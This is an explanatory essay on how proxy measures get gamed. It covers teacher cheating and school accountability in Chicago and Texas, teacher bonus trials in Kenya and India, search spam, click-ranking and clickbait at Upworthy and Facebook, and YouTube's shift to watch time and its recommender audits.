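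In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) estimated how likely each child was to give each possible answer to each question, based on the child's past scores and background. They then measured how far a class departed from these estimates in four ways. The first finds the least likely block of identical answers that any group of pupils gave to consecutive questions, which catches a teacher who fills in the same stretch on many sheets. A more careful teacher might change answers to scattered questions, so the second measures how closely pupils' answers agree overall, and the third checks whether they agree unusually often on just a few questions. The fourth picks out children who miss easy questions but get hard ones right.

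The method combines the measures by ranking every class on each one, squaring the ranks and adding the squares. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme results. With 100 classes and two measures, a class that ranks 98th on one and 2nd on the other scores 9,608, while a class that ranks 50th on both scores 5,000, although each class's unsquared ranks add up to 100.

Up to roughly the 90th percentile of oddness in answers, classes with odder answers were no more likely than others to have a jump in test scores followed by a drop. Above that point, such swings became much more frequent. Jacob and Levitt assumed that the rate would have stayed flat without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. This gives a minimum, because a teacher who changes a few different answers on each sheet may leave no visible pattern.

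In spring 2002, the city's schools chief, Arne Duncan, let Jacob and Levitt try their method for detecting cheating by teachers. They chose roughly 120 classes for a second test, which had different questions and was run by specially trained staff three to four weeks after the official one. Some classes had suspicious answers, with or without large gains. Others had large gains but normal answers, for comparison, and the rest were chosen at random or because of anonymous tips. Scores fell steeply in the suspected classes, while the classes with large gains and normal answers kept almost all of their improvement, as did the randomly chosen ones. The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for such cheating.

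Teachers cheated more often in weak schools that risked probation and in grades where a new rule required pupils to pass the test to move up, which is good evidence that the stakes increased cheating. But according to Jacob, the increase could explain only a very small part of the rise in Chicago's scores. Phelps attributed the inflated scores of the 1980s to lax security that let teachers cheat, but that explanation doesn't account for Chicago's rise in the 1990s.

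### Pupils near the pass mark

Many accountability systems count how many pupils reach a set score. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and tutoring adds six points to any pupil's score. A school with three pupils, scoring 35, 55 and 80, can improve its pass rate only by tutoring the one at 55. If the school were judged by its average score, it would gain two points whichever pupil it tutored.

Chicago's results loosely fit this pattern. Pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates below or above them, but differences between schools were larger than differences between pupils. Jacob took this to mean that schools mostly changed what they did for everybody. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined the same city under both the 1996 policy and the later federal law. After each reform, scores rose clearly among pupils in the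 middle of the range, but not among the weakest, who had little chance of passing. Results for the strongest pupils were mixed.

Ballou and Springer (2009) looked for the same trade-off on a larger scale, with more than two million pupils in seven states between 2002–03 and 2005–06. In the first years of the federal law, not every grade's results counted, so they could compare years when a pupil's score mattered to the school with years when it did not. They found that schools did favour pupils near the pass mark, as expected, but the effect on any one pupil was not large, so schools probably did not abandon the others.

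### Bonuses in Kenya and India

Every Chicago school came under the new rules in the same year, so Jacob had to estimate the policy's effect from trends. Two trials elsewhere randomly chose which schools would get rewards, which makes cause and effect easier to establish.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. Teachers in half of them could win prizes worth up to 43 per cent of a month's salary if their school did well or improved on the district exams. Pupils who missed the exam counted as low scores, which gave schools a reason not to leave anyone out. More pupils took the exams, and results rose on the papers that counted towards the prizes, but not on a separate test without prizes. Teachers were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught in much the same way, but they held more exam preparation sessions.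 The gains faded after the prizes ended.

The trial in India had a different outcome. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) tested bonuses in rural government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, a south-eastern state. Teachers' bonuses rose with their pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in comparison schools. They did better both on routine textbook exercises and on questions that tested understanding. They also scored higher in science and social studies, which earned teachers no bonus.

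Teachers did not turn up more often in either country, and in both they reported or held extra classes, so the contrast can't be explained simply by lazy teachers in one and diligent teachers in the other. One difference is that the Indian test included unfamiliar questions that pupils could not answer from memory, so preparing for it required some understanding. Learning mathematics and reading may also have helped children with science, in which case k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula was negative. The reward formulas, the exams and much else about the two school systems also differed. The two trials can show that rewards sometimes work and sometimes do not, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

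### No Child Left Behind and Texas

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, had meanwhile made test-based accountability national in the United States. States had to test pupils in grades three to eight every year and judge schools by the results. A school that failed for several years had to let pupils transfer and had to pay for private tutoring, and it could eventually have its staff replaced or be closed.

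State tests were a poor guide to whether the 2002 law worked, for the reasons already seen in Texas and Kentucky. Economists instead used NAEP, a federal test with no stakes for schools. The law changed little in states that had already penalised weak schools, so these served as a comparison for states where the penalties were new. By 2007, fourth-graders in the newly affected states scored roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics than would have been expected without the law. Eighth-grade mathematics improved mainly among low achievers, and there was no clear gain in reading. The mathematics result is hard to attribute to score inflation, since schools had no reason to prepare for NAEP.

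A higher test score at age ten may still make little difference at twenty-five. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 pupils who entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999 through college and into work. Texas rated each school by the share of tenth-graders who passed the state exam. It calculated this share separately for each subject and for each group of pupils (white, black, Hispanic and poor) that was large enough, and the lowest figure decided the school's rating. To avoid the bottom rating, Low-Performing, a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. The requirement for the higher rating of Recognized rose from 70 to 80 per cent.

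Because the thresholds rose, a school where 38 per cent of pupils were likely to pass was safe in 1996 but in danger by 1998, although its pupils had hardly changed. Deming and colleagues used this change to compare pupils who entered the same school in safe and risky years. They estimated each school's risk from pupils' eighth-grade scores and backgrounds, and did the same for schools that had a chance of the Recognized rating. In their main estimates, pressure had the following effects on all pupils and on those who had failed an eighth-grade exam. Results marked n.s. could easily be due to chance.

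| Outcome | At risk of lowest rating: all | At risk of lowest rating: earlier failure | Near higher rating: all | Near higher rating: earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +0.8 points | +4.7 points | +0.6 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) |
| Attended a four-year college | +0.6 points | +1.9 points | −0.7 (n.s.) | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +0.4 points | +1.3 points | −0.3 (n.s.) | −0.7 points |
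| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$141 (n.s.) | +$298 | −$232 (n.s.) | −$748 |

At schools in danger of the lowest rating, the pupils who had struggled gained the most. The share of them who earned a degree rose by 1.3 percentage points, a sizeable gain given that only about 5 per cent normally did. The study's summary reports that average earnings at age 25 were around 1 per cent higher, but in the main estimates that gain is statistically clear only for pupils who had failed an exam.

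At schools that hoped for the higher rating, the weakest pupils did worse. Deming and colleagues trace the difference to how a school could most easily raise its rating. As in Chicago, the scores of pupils in special education did not count. If 15 pupils in a group of 20 pass and the threshold is 80 per cent, the school can move two of the five who fail into special education and raise the pass rate from 75 to 83 per cent. If 35 pupils in a group of 100 pass and the threshold is 40 per cent, the school would have to move 13, which is harder to do and to explain.

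The real schools resembled these two cases. Those near the bottom averaged 212 pupils in a year, of whom 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade mathematics. Those near the higher rating averaged 114 pupils, of whom 84 per cent had passed. Low scorers at schools near the higher rating were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, which more than doubled the usual rate of 2 per cent. They no longer had to pass the state exam to graduate, and they completed fewer mathematics courses. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for who was in special education, the harm to low scorers disappeared from their estimates. This suggests that reclassification caused the harm but does not prove it, because other things may have changed for the same children.

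At the schools in danger, pupils took more mathematics, including courses well beyond the exam, which tested roughly eighth-grade material. By preparing pupils for a narrow test, teachers seem to have helped them go on to algebra and precalculus, which supported the goal. These schools also appear to have added staff, especially to remedial classes.

*When Does Accountability Work?*, the research team's own account for general readers in Education Next, reports that the good and bad effects on low-scoring pupils roughly cancelled out across Texas, because high-scoring schools had fewer such pupils. It recommends that the federal government enforce a minimum standard, much as it regulates food and drugs, rather than grade schools all the way up the scale. But other things mattered besides the height of the threshold. A small school near the bottom might have reclassified pupils too, and a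 higher standard might do less harm if every pupil's score counted. The study also cannot show whether Texas pupils were better off than they would have been without accountability, since every school it compared worked under the same system.

### Where American policy and evidence stand

Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. Pupils still take tests every year from grade three to grade eight and once in high school, but states have much more say over how to rate schools and what to do about weak ones. Several states have since changed their own testing rules. In 2024 Massachusetts voters abolished the rule that pupils must pass the state exam to graduate, and in 2025 Texas passed a law to replace its annual test with three shorter ones from 2027–28.

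Recent studies of long-run effects are moderately favourable to accountability. Mansfield and Slichter (*The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, 2026) estimate that a typical system with high-stakes tests in seven grades added 0.1 years to pupils' education. They also found higher incomes and more skilled jobs, but could not distinguish these effects from chance in most versions of their analysis. Eren, Figlio and colleagues (*School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, 2023) studied a Southern state and found that pupils whose school had received a lower rating at the bottom of the scale were less likely to become involved in crime as adults. These pupils also relied less on welfare, at least until their early thirties. This agrees with the Texas finding that pressure helps most at failing schools, and extends it to outcomes that teachers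 could not coach pupils for.

The most active dispute is about Mississippi's reading scores. In 2013 the state passed a law to hold back third-graders who could not read at a basic level and give them extra help, as fourteen states and the District of Columbia had done by 2012. It also introduced early screening, reading coaches for weak schools and phonics training for teachers. Mississippi's fourth-graders had long been among the worst readers in the country, but their average NAEP score rose from 209 in 2013 to 219 in 2024, while the national average fell. Critics argue that a state that keeps its weakest readers in third grade will naturally have higher fourth-grade scores.

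How much this explains depends on how the children who are held back score a year later. Suppose a state has 100 pupils, of whom 90 would score 222 on the fourth-grade test and 10 would score 182, for an average of 218. In the first year of the policy, the ten repeat third grade and the average rises to 222, although nobody reads any better. The next year, those ten reach fourth grade and take the test. If the extra year has raised their scores to 192, the average in a typical later year is 219. The lasting gain is one point, and it comes from children who do read better, though they are also a year older than their classmates.

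On these figures, retention alone would account for well under ten points. The timing also counts against retention as the main explanation, because Mississippi's average had already reached 214 in early 2015, before the state held back any third-grader under the new rule. That doesn't rule retention out entirely, since schools might have held children back in earlier grades in anticipation, as Chicago's did. A more serious worry is whether the early gains will last, because the state's eighth-graders read no better in 2024 than in 2013.

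Holding children back can also help them learn. A study of the records of about 148,000 third- and sixth-graders in Chicago found that repeating a grade may have raised achievement among weak third-graders, according to the Harvard Gazette (2004). Jacob, who worked on the study, credited remedial education and cautioned that the longer-run effects still needed tracking. For Mississippi, comparing children born in the same year, whatever their grade, would separate better reading from the effect of being a year older, but NAEP publishes its state results only by grade.

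## Ranking by clicks and the rise of clickbait, 1998–2014

Website owners in the 1990s faced much the same temptation as teachers with a predictable exam. A high place in a search engine's results brought them visitors, and they could work out what put a page there. Search engines were meant to give people the pages that best met their needs, but they had to infer those needs from very little text. A 1999 study of AltaVista, the main search engine before Google, found that queries averaged 2.35 words. Someone who types the names of two cities, for example, may want a train timetable or a comparison of rents.

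### Search spam, from keywords to links

Search engines of that period relied mainly on matching words, according to *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024). The more closely a page's text matched the query, the more likely it was to appear in the results. This worked tolerably while people wrote pages for readers. Then site owners began repeating popular search terms, a practice known as keyword stuffing, or hiding them on the page, for instance in white text on a white background. A page could now match a query perfectly and be useless to the person who typed it. Deepak P and colleagues class this as an adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

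Google, founded in 1998, relied much more on links. Its PageRank formula scores a page by the number of links to it, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Until then, people had mostly linked to pages they found useful. Links were trustworthy because little depended on them, as with the census figures in Campbell's Chicago. Once links brought visitors, site owners began to trade them, buy them and build networks of pages that existed only to link to one another.

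Links were still harder to fake than keywords. Suppose a dentist creates 1,000 empty pages that all link to her own site. A plain count of links would put her far ahead of a rival with 50 links from newspapers and hospitals. Under PageRank, a link from a page that nobody else links to carries little weight, so she needs many more empty pages or some links from respected sites. Deepak P and colleagues doubt that secrecy can protect a search engine's formula when so many clever people are trying to work it out. They favour the advice to choose a proxy that adversaries can do little to change. A site owner controls every word on their own page but has much less control over links from other sites.

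### How click ranking works

Clicks come from readers, unlike words and links, which come from the people who publish pages. A news site might have several hundred articles and room for ten headlines on its front page. It logs which headlines it showed each visitor, in what order, and which ones the visitor clicked. It uses this log to train a model that predicts the chance of a click. When the next visitor arrives, the site runs the model on every article and shows the ten with the highest predictions, highest first. It then adds the new clicks to the log, retrains the model and repeats the process.

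A simple model of this kind has a weight for each feature of the headline, the publisher and the reader. It adds up the weights that apply, to give a total s, and turns the total into a probability:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose an ordinary headline has a total of −3, which gives a predicted chance of a click of 4.7 per cent. If headlines with the words "you won't believe" have drawn more clicks than the model predicted, training will give that phrase a positive weight. With a weight of 0.7, the total rises to −2.3 and the prediction to 9.1 per cent. The site will then favour any headline that contains the phrase, even one that nobody has clicked yet.

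People pay most attention to the top of a list, so an article in first place gets clicks that it would not get in eighth place. A model trained on the click log that does not account for position will attribute those extra clicks to the headline and keep the article at the top. Sites can reduce this error by including position in the model or by showing some articles in random order.

Clicks were an obvious proxy because they are plentiful, immediate and cheap to collect. A large site records millions a day as a by-product of running its servers. A survey reaches few readers, and a cancelled subscription may come months after the articles that caused it. Measuring clicks also exposes mistaken hunches. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Sometimes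 a click is also very close to what the business wants. Microsoft's property site earned a fee when visitors went through to a partner's site from a "Find a home" box. The company tried six designs, and the best raised revenue by almost 10 per cent because more people clicked.

Clicks are only an indirect measure of a reader's satisfaction, because people click before they read. A headline can also tell readers all they wanted to know, such as the result of a match, so that they don't need to click.

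Suppose an editor has two headlines for the same article, and each gets 1,000 showings.

| Per 1,000 showings | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Clickthrough rate | 5% | 9% |
| Clicks | 50 | 90 |
| Share of clickers who are satisfied | 80% | 30% |
| Satisfied readers | 40 | 27 |
| Disappointed readers | 10 | 63 |

A click ranker picks B. The site gains 40 clicks, but it has 13 fewer satisfied readers and 53 more disappointed ones, and its log shows only the gain. The quantity the editor wants is a product:

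satisfied readers per showing = clickthrough rate × share of clickers who are satisfied

Click ranking uses only the clickthrough rate, which is harmless when every headline satisfies about the same share of the readers who click on it. If B also satisfied 80 per cent of its clickers, it would satisfy 72 readers to A's 40 and should rank higher. It would still come out ahead if it satisfied only 45 per cent. But the easiest ways to raise the clickthrough rate, such as exaggerating or leaving out the main fact, tend to lower the satisfied share. A ranker that starts out with honest headlines may therefore do well until publishers notice which headlines it ranks highly and change how they write.

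### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Click and search counts can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit them. A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, these users each made over 10 per cent more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30 per cent. Two of the main long-term goals set by Bing's executives were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so by those measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

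People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more useful beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, they broke down the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

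A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an invented example, 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If users later tire of the search engine and have only 8 sessions a month, still with 2.2 queries in each, the total falls to 17,600.

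The number of users cannot serve as a criterion, because the experiment fixes how many people see each version. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling, and a fall may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted fewer queries per session, but only if users completed their tasks, which is hard to observe. They therefore made sessions per user a key component of Bing's criterion and aimed to increase it, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

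This measure is still a proxy. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count the tasks people brought to Bing, but had no good way to identify them. They also assumed that a better experience would eventually attract more users, which this kind of experiment cannot test. Better measures can also be slow to produce a clear result. For several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer did not narrow the margin of error in the estimated effect. Clicks rarely have this problem, which helps to explain why companies kept using them.

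Bing still counts revenue, but weighs it against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later textbook by Kohavi and two co-authors. The chapter warns that a company that judged by revenue alone might plaster its site with advertisements. Something similar had happened at Amazon. Greg Linden (2012), who had worked there, recalled on his blog that pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff showed that they made customers less happy in the long run. The pop-ups were harder to recognise as a mistake than the severe Bing bug, because they were an ordinary business decision that the test results supported.

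### What Upworthy's tests found

News publishers took up the same methods a little later. Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters", put new headlines on stories and videos from elsewhere on the web. An early success was a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Upworthy retitled it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it drew 17 million views. In November 2013 the site had 80 million visitors.

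Upworthy tested nearly everything it published. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising few, the site showed each visitor one of them at random, and a dashboard counted the clicks. An editor decided when to stop the test and usually published the winner. Matias, Munger and colleagues obtained the company's records and published them in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021). The archive covers January 2013 to April 2015 and contains 32,487 tests, with 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks.

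A single Upworthy test was noisy. On average, a test compared between four and five versions, each with 3,569 showings and 54 clicks, according to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on choosing headlines by their early clicks. A headline expected to get 54 clicks will get fewer than 47 or more than 61 about one time in three by chance alone. Picking the version with the most clicks therefore risked regressional failure. Upworthy's editors increased that risk by watching the results as they came in and stopping the test when they were satisfied.

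Thousands of tests together can reveal much smaller effects. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to study how positive and negative words affect clicks. They developed their method on a small part of the data, registered their predictions, and tested them on the rest. Removing tests with only one headline left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines. They used a standard dictionary to count negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and positive words such as "love", "pretty" and "beautiful". Because they compared headlines for the same story, they could rule out the explanation that sad events attract more readers than happy ones.

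In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the clickthrough rate by 2.3 per cent in relative terms, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. At the average clickthrough rate of 1.39 per cent, 100,000 showings would produce 1,390 clicks. One more negative word would add about 32, and one more positive word would remove about 14. No editor could have seen this in a single test, because reliably detecting such a small difference would take well over a million showings of each headline. But a program that learns from millions of clicks can detect effects of this size and apply them to every story. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, but its readers still clicked slightly more on negative wording.

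The choice of headline as a whole mattered far more than any one word. Four headlines for a story about cannabis had clickthrough rates from 0.58 to 0.94 per cent. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) give an example of two headlines for the same article with rates of 12.3 and 5.5 per cent. In their 24,333 pairs of headlines, negative emotion words again went with more clicks, as did greater length, "a" or "an", and pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they", while "we" went with fewer. Simple language also went with more clicks, but the correlation in *Reading dies in complexity* was close to zero, at 0.022.

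These differences may not be due to particular words. Upworthy randomised which headline people saw, but its editors wrote the headlines, and two versions usually differed in several ways at once. A headline with "awful" in it, for example, may also have told a better story. *Causal text*, a paper on this kind of analysis, points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of one word from the effect of the rest of the headline.

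A reader of the archive also noticed a fault in the data: some tests had shown some versions more often than others. According to Matias (2024), the likely cause was a system that stored copies of pages. Between June 2013 and January 2014, it probably gave every visitor the same version for a while before moving on to the next. The fault may have affected 22 per cent of the tests. Robertson's team and Gligorić's both repeated their analyses without those tests, and their results hardly changed.

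### How much to leave out

Upworthy became famous for "curiosity gap" headlines, which tell readers just enough to make them want the rest. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether these headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) list nine results in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, of which three favoured plain headlines, two favoured curiosity and four showed no clear difference. They suspected that the answer depends on how much a headline leaves out, and used 8,977 of Upworthy's tests to check.

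They measured each headline's concreteness, the degree to which its words refer to things people can perceive. On the scale they used, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. They gave names of people, places and organisations a 5, then averaged the scores of the words in each headline. These averages agreed fairly well with the judgements of 176 volunteers (a correlation of 0.61).

When all the headlines in a test were very vague, the more concrete ones got more clicks. For the vaguest tests, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's model predicts a clickthrough rate of 0.91 per cent for a more concrete headline and 0.86 per cent for a vaguer one. For the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06 per cent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 per cent for the vaguer one. Adding detail significantly helped in only 8.7 per cent of tests, the vaguest ones, and significantly hurt in 50.9 per cent. Readers did click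 less on headlines that told them almost nothing, but this seldom restrained Upworthy's editors, who more often lost clicks by saying too much. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that the site's audience may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

These studies can't show whether people liked what they found after clicking, because the archive doesn't record reading time or satisfaction for individual headlines. Research on reading suggests that what attracts clicks can differ from what keeps people reading. At Upworthy, words associated with sadness slightly raised clicks, and words associated with fear lowered them. *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (American Marketing Association, 2023) describes a separate project that followed 600,000 reading sessions on 35,000 pieces of content. One of the researchers told the association that sad language discouraged people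 from reading on, while anxious language encouraged them. The two projects covered different texts and readers, so the contrast between their results is only suggestive.

Upworthy's methods also seem to have become less effective over time. In Robertson and colleagues' analysis, later headlines did much worse than earlier ones, and the difference was far larger than the effect of positive or negative words. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new, which is plausible because many other publishers had copied it by then. Changes in the site's layout and audience may also have contributed. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

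### Facebook's measures of August 2014

Much of Upworthy's traffic came through Facebook, whose News Feed ranked posts partly by clicks. In August 2014, Facebook's El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced a change to the feed in *News Feed FYI*. They defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click "without telling them much information about what they will see". Such posts got many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher, which brought still more clicks. El-Arini and Tang worried that these posts would drown out those from friends and from pages people cared about.

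Facebook first cited a survey in which people preferred, 80 per cent of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before clicking. This stated preference seems to conflict with Upworthy's results, in which vaguer headlines often won. Both can be true, because a person may click on a teasing headline out of curiosity and still wish there were fewer of them. But people may also give a survey the answer that sounds sensible, and Facebook's announcement did not say how many people it had asked or how it had worded the question.

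As well as using the survey, Facebook began to consider how long people stayed away after clicking a link, because someone who comes straight back has probably not found what they wanted. YouTube had already moved from clicks towards viewing time in 2012. Facebook also compared the number of clicks on a link with the number of likes, comments and shares. Many clicks but few of these responses suggested that the article had disappointed its readers.

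Both signals would have identified headline B as clickbait. If satisfied readers stay to read the article and disappointed ones return at once, 80 per cent of those who click on A stay, but only 30 per cent of those who click on B. If one satisfied reader in ten also likes or shares the article, A gets 4 such responses from 50 clicks, or 8 per cent, and B gets about 3 from 90, or 3 per cent.

The signals can also mislead. A reader who clicks to check a train time may return satisfied within ten seconds. Someone who reads a long article about an illness may find it valuable but not want to tell their friends. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click on news in private but share it in public, where they have a reputation to think about. A ranking that rewards discussion therefore favours articles that people want others to see them reading. Facebook also continued to treat clicks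 as a sign of quality. In the same announcement, it said it would favour links in its standard format, with a headline and a short extract, over links in photo captions, partly because the extract helped people decide whether to click and partly because the format got twice as many clicks.

Facebook expected the change to reduce the reach of only a small set of publishers, those that often posted such headlines and whose readers seldom stayed. Nieman Lab (2014) noted that the change did not demote posts for their wording. A publisher could keep writing teasing headlines as long as people read and discussed the articles. In August 2016 Facebook said that people still wanted to see fewer clickbait stories, and Poynter (2016) reported that Facebook would now also act on wording, by cutting down on headlines "that intentionally leave out crucial information".

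## From clicks to watch time and long-term measures, 2012–2022

YouTube moved away from clicks two years before Facebook did. Its search results and suggestions had favoured videos that attracted views. Because a view began with a click, uploaders could gain an audience with a misleading thumbnail, the still image that advertises a video. In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, or how long people spend watching, and later that year it did the same for search.

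### Why YouTube chose watch time

YouTube wrote in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post for video makers, that its earlier system had favoured videos that drew clicks over videos that held people's attention. A thumbnail can persuade someone to click but can't keep them watching. The company therefore set out to suggest videos that would increase a viewer's total watch time across the suggested video and those that followed. It reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they had found.

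The post also gave commercial reasons. The average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do", and more viewing gave its partners more chances to earn money. Watch time therefore served as a proxy for two different goals, viewer satisfaction and business growth.

YouTube reported that watch time rose immediately, and took longer average views as a sign that its suggestions were more engaging. When it extended the change to search, it described the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching". But a system that selects videos for watch time should raise watch time whether or not viewers are happier. A survey of viewers would have been a better check.

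Some video makers were already shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others were lengthening them to gain more watch time. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire, because it counted how much watch time a video added to the whole visit.

### How a model learned to predict watch time

By 2016 YouTube was using neural networks to make recommendations. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one network that picks candidates from the catalogue and another that ranks them by estimating how long people will watch each time a video is shown. The system uses watch time because ranking by clickthrough rate often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017).

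The method is a small change to the click model described earlier, which adds up weights to a total s and predicts a click with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). In that model, e^s is the odds of a click, meaning the number of showings with a click divided by the number without. YouTube's engineers changed how much each showing counts in training. A showing without a click counts as 1, while a showing with a click counts as its watch time, as *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains. The odds then become

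e^s = total watch time / showings without a click

Most showings get no click, so this is close to the average watch time per showing. In the invented example below, video B has the more tempting thumbnail.

| Per 1,000 showings | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 90 |
| Minutes watched per click | 4 | 1 |
| Total minutes watched | 200 | 90 |
| Showings without a click | 950 | 910 |
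| Odds the model learns | 0.211 | 0.099 |
| True minutes per showing | 0.200 | 0.090 |

Ranking by clicks would put B first, but the new model scores A much higher. Its estimates are slightly too high because it divides by only the showings that did not lead to a click, but the error makes little difference when clicks are rare.

Watch time per showing is the clickthrough rate multiplied by the minutes watched per click. The minutes are a proxy for the share of clickers who are satisfied, which ranking by clicks ignores. This works reasonably well if people keep watching what they like and the videos are similar in length. But suppose one video shows how to mend a dripping tap in two minutes, and another takes twelve minutes to explain the same repair. Fifty people watch all of the first and mend their taps, which adds up to 100 minutes. Fifty others each spend six minutes searching the second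 for the part they need, which adds up to 300 minutes, so the model scores the second video three times as high.

YouTube also used watch time to judge its live A/B tests, according to the 2017 summary. Watch time was therefore both the training target and the measure of success, so a change that made people watch longer without satisfying them would have looked like an improvement in both training and testing.

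### Conspiracy videos and "quality watch time"

The best-known critic of the new target was Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations. "Watch time was the priority," he told the Guardian, as quoted by Katzowitz in the Daily Dot. In KQED's *Ex-Employee Says YouTube's Algorithm Favors Conspiracy Theory Videos*, Chaslot argued that the target favoured conspiracy theories because someone who comes to think that everybody else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube.

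He supported this with counts of recommended videos. After a video on climate change, 70 per cent of the recommendations claimed that climate change was a hoax, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube recommends alternative facts* (2017). On whether the earth is flat or round, 90 per cent promoted the flat-earth theory. These counts cover only a few topics, and the flat-earth figure is probably high partly because few people make videos arguing that the earth is round. The counts also can't show that watch time was the cause. Showing that would require a comparison with a recommender optimised for a different target.

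YouTube told VICE News (2018), for *How YouTube's Algorithm Prioritizes Conspiracy Theories*, that it still considered watch time but now considered user satisfaction too. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported that a spokeswoman said the company made this change in 2016 and judged satisfaction from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Their sources described two more measures that YouTube had introduced in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people looking at their phones, but the company had not decided how to calculate it.

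The difficulty was partly technical. Reza Zadeh, who ran a video-analysis company, told Bergen and Shaw that software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied it. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, warned against a score based only on viewers' feedback, because it would assume that audiences dislike extremist videos. She cited Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also abuse the like and dislike buttons. Many had disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against the company's policies for video makers.

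Lewis's objection goes further than the complaint about clickbait. A misleading headline disappoints the person who clicks on it, so it would score poorly on a better measure of that person's satisfaction. But a video that pleases its audience and harms other people would score well even on a perfect measure of viewers' satisfaction. A company that cares about such harm has to measure something besides its users' satisfaction.

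### Do recommendations make viewers more extreme?

Critics also accused YouTube of gradually leading people towards extreme politics. A systematic review of research on its recommendations found seven studies of routes to extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. That could simply mean that such videos were easy to reach. In one of the seven, users could reach extremist content within two clicks of a video made to oppose it, but this doesn't show how many people do so.

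In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues studied the site's recommendations using 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Partisan accounts received recommendations that matched their politics. As the accounts followed successive recommendations, a growing share came from conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts, though the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology.

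To tell how much a recommender affects what people watch, researchers need to know what people would have watched without it. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this by replaying the histories of real users. They chose 125 histories, including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, from a panel of 87,988 Americans recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the real user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top suggestion.

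The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

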